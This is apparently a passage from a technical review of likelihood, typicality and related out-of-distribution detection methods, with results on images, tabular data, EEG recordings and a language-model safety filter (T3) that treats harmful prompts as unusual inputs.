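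They overstate one half of this example when they write that a point at distance √d from the origin looks highly atypical by its average. This is true of the point whose coordinates all equal 1, but nearly every other point at that distance has an average close to zero.

In the paper's other example, a model represents dogs in more detail than cats, having learned the frequencies of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a condition the paper leaves out, any dog looks about 100 times less likely than any cat. This difference is irrelevant and harmful if the aim is to detect other animals.

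The example illustrates the low-likelihood rule, and a typicality test behaves differently on it. Suppose dogs and cats each make up half of the data, and the model wrongly assigns foxes a probability of 0.005 (an invented number, small enough to ignore when computing the entropy).

| Image | Probability, by breed | Deviation from entropy | Probability, by species | Deviation from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
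| One dog breed | 0.0005 | 2.3 nats | 0.5 | 0 |
| One cat breed | 0.05 | 2.3 nats | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fox | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 | 4.6 nats |

When animals are represented by breed, the typicality test treats dogs and cats alike, which is an improvement. But the fox falls exactly between them and looks more typical than any animal in the training data. When animals are represented by species, both the typicality test and the low-likelihood rule flag the fox.

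Li and colleagues argue for coarser representations. They recommend modelling a representation h(x) that keeps the attributes needed to recognise OOD data "and ideally nothing more". Those attributes depend on what the user means by OOD, and the researchers admit that the right h may be hard to specify even when that meaning is clear.

A learned representation can also discard the differences between in-distribution and OOD inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped almost entirely, and a detector based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of 0.537. With ImageNet classifiers, keeping only the most useful feature directions improved the same type of detector by more than ten percentage points on average. But they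 needed the OOD data to find those directions, and the directions that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

Better density estimation does not guarantee better detection in feature space either. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 classifier, and detection improved steadily as they deliberately worsened the fit by simplifying the covariance.

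### Density on learned image features

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether likelihood fails only in pixel space. They show that flagging low-likelihood inputs is optimal if OOD data are uniform in the chosen space. The density ratio then depends only on the in-distribution density p(x), so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other detector has a higher AUROC. Adding a second threshold to flag unusually high likelihoods could not help in such a space.

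They conjecture that a suitable space always exists. If the OOD density is positive on a convex region, the Knothe–Rosenblatt map for the OOD distribution produces one, but building the map requires knowing that distribution. The density of ordinary data in that space is p(x)/p(x | OOD), so the method would be equivalent to using a density ratio.

The experiment used a diffusion model trained on image features from a ResNet-18 classifier, with the likelihood computed along the path to noise. The result was compared with six leading detectors that use the same classifier. The table gives AUROCs for near-OOD images, which resemble the training data (as CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10), and for far-OOD images, which do not (such as handwritten digits).

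| Training data | OOD group | Diffusion likelihood | Its latent term only | Single Gaussian | Best of six detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.754 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.705 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.672 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.709 | 0.837 |
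| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.638 | 0.711 | 0.772 | 0.939 |

On CIFAR-10, the reversal disappears when the likelihoods are computed on a classifier's features instead of pixels. The plain low-likelihood rule then scores 0.93 against SVHN and 0.86 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.87 and 0.55 for the typicality test on Glow's pixel likelihoods. The comparison favors the classifier's features, because the classifier was trained on the CIFAR-10 labels and the pixel models were not.

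On ImageNet-200, near-OOD detection is little better than guessing. The features still contain the necessary information, since all six competitors start from the same classifier. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes, which is consistent with a single Gaussian scoring better. They didn't run a typicality test, so their results don't show whether a second threshold would have helped.

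### Tabular data

Rows of a table have no single natural scale either. An analyst may record income or its logarithm, and if one person earns 100 times as much as another, switching between the two changes the difference between their log-densities by 4.6 nats. The low-likelihood rule still worked well with a simple flow on the 47 tabular datasets of Kim and colleagues, where it beat the typicality test on every aggregate measure. By the earlier formula for the loss in score from a second threshold, typicality would score about 0.76 on a dataset where the low-likelihood rule scores 0.86.

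Kim and colleagues count a result as counterintuitive only if most competing detectors do better than likelihood and even the smallest of their leads is large. That definition is demanding, since one competitor with a tiny lead is enough to keep a result from counting. But they also report that the largest margin by which any competitor beat the flow on any dataset was 0.166. No result in the tables is close to the AUROC of 0.064 for SVHN.

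They tested their dimension-based explanation by reducing images to fewer, nearly independent components and training a flow on those components. The table gives the AUROC of the low-likelihood rule.

| Training data | OOD inputs | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

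Reducing the number of dimensions weakens the reversal but doesn't correct it, and it weakens correct rankings too. Low dimension may therefore explain why there are no dramatic reversals on tabular data, but it doesn't explain why likelihood works so well there.

The other explanation is that the columns of a table depend on one another less than pixels do. Kim and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of each dataset, the number of directions in which the data really vary, and divided it by the number of features. The ratio was 0.4% for CIFAR-10 pixels and between 39% and 81% for four tabular datasets they list.

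The flow beat all six deep-learning competitors on nine of ten sets of image and text features from pretrained networks, where the task was to find anomalies within each dataset. The scores ranged from 0.953 on CIFAR-10 features to 0.584 on SVHN features and 0.501 on film reviews, where no method did much better than guessing. Learned features thus removed the reversal, though some tasks remained difficult.

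### Brain recordings

In their EEG benchmark, Bomatter and Gouk computed the likelihood, typicality, DoSE and SITN scores from the same continuous flow. They trained it on two-second segments of EEG recordings from a hospital dataset of more than 2,300 people. With 19 channels and 100 samples a second, each segment has 3,800 numbers, somewhat more than a CIFAR-10 image. They then altered held-out segments to mimic problems that could occur in a clinic, such as a wrong filter setting or electrodes plugged in at the wrong place. The results below are AUROCs for single segments.

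| Alteration | Low-likelihood rule | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies above 45 Hz removed | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.505 | 0.822 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz removed | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz removed | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
| Sampled at 125 Hz | 0.369 | 0.559 | 0.556 | 0.947 |
| Sampled at 200 Hz | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
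| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Different reference electrode (Cz) | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Average of all 15 settings | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The entropy decomposition explains this pattern. Filtering and faster sampling leave part of a segment's frequency range almost empty, which makes the segment's values easier to predict from one another and lowers its entropy. Its likelihood therefore rises, and the low-likelihood rule fails. Typicality helps when the rise is large, but it performs close to chance on mild alterations. Shuffling channels rearranges the numbers without lowering the entropy, so the low-likelihood rule works there, and typicality does worse because of its second threshold. DoSE improves on typicality mainly for shuffled channels and re-referencing, by up to 0.08. On a second EEG dataset, DoSE narrowly beat SITN in two cases,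 re-referencing and the strongest removal of high frequencies.

An EEG channel records a voltage relative to a reference, and changing that reference is a change of coordinates in Le Lan and Dinh's sense. Bomatter and Gouk trained on voltages relative to the average of all channels, which can be converted to voltages relative to Cz, the electrode at the top of the head, and back again without loss. Under the invariance principle, the conversion doesn't make the patient more anomalous. A user would still want the converted recording to be flagged, because the model was trained on the old coordinates. The principle compares models trained separately in each coordinate system, whereas here only the inputs change. The change is also easy to detect, since the 19 voltages in the training data always sum to zero and the converted ones generally don't.

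The alarm is useful in practice because the change in sampling rate also makes classification less accurate. Bomatter and Gouk trained a separate classifier to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones. It was right 80.5% of the time on unaltered segments, but only 67.5% when half of the segments had been sampled at 200 Hz, which implies about 54% on the altered half.

### Text

A recent safety filter for language models takes its name from typicality but tests something else. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, treat harmful prompts as OOD inputs and train only on about 40,000 safe ones. Their method, T3, never compares a log-likelihood with an entropy. It works in three steps:

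1. Three pretrained text encoders each turn a prompt into a vector of length 1.
2. For each encoder, T3 computes four statistics from nearest neighbours, such as how many safe prompts have the new one among their neighbours.
3. A mixture of Gaussians or a one-class SVM, fitted to the twelve statistics of safe prompts, scores how unusual the new values are.

This method is closer to DoSE than to the 2019 test, and its paper shares an author with DoSE, Warren Morningstar. Two of the four statistics use a prompt's neighbours among the other test prompts, so the prompt's score depends partly on which other prompts the user is testing.

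One preliminary experiment resembles the annulus test and shows how much the coordinates matter. Ganguly and colleagues measured how far 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts lay from the average safe text in an encoder's space. Ordinary distance gave an AUROC of 0.733, while Mahalanobis distance, which first rescales the space so that safe texts vary equally in all directions, gave 0.944. The rescaling greatly changed the ranking by distance, although it would not have changed a ranking by density, because it is linear.

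Ganguly and colleagues report large gains over specialised safety models. At a threshold that catches 95% of the harmful texts, T3 with the SVM wrongly flags 2.0% of safe prompts on the OffensEval benchmark, compared with 75.2% for the best baseline, and 3.5% on the Davidson benchmark, compared with 61.7%. But the safe prompts are instructions to a chatbot, while these two benchmarks consist of Twitter posts. A detector could score well by distinguishing posts from instructions without recognising harm, and it would then also flag harmless posts. Their result on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, is some evidence against this explanation, since T3 wrongly refused 75% fewer of them than traditional methods.
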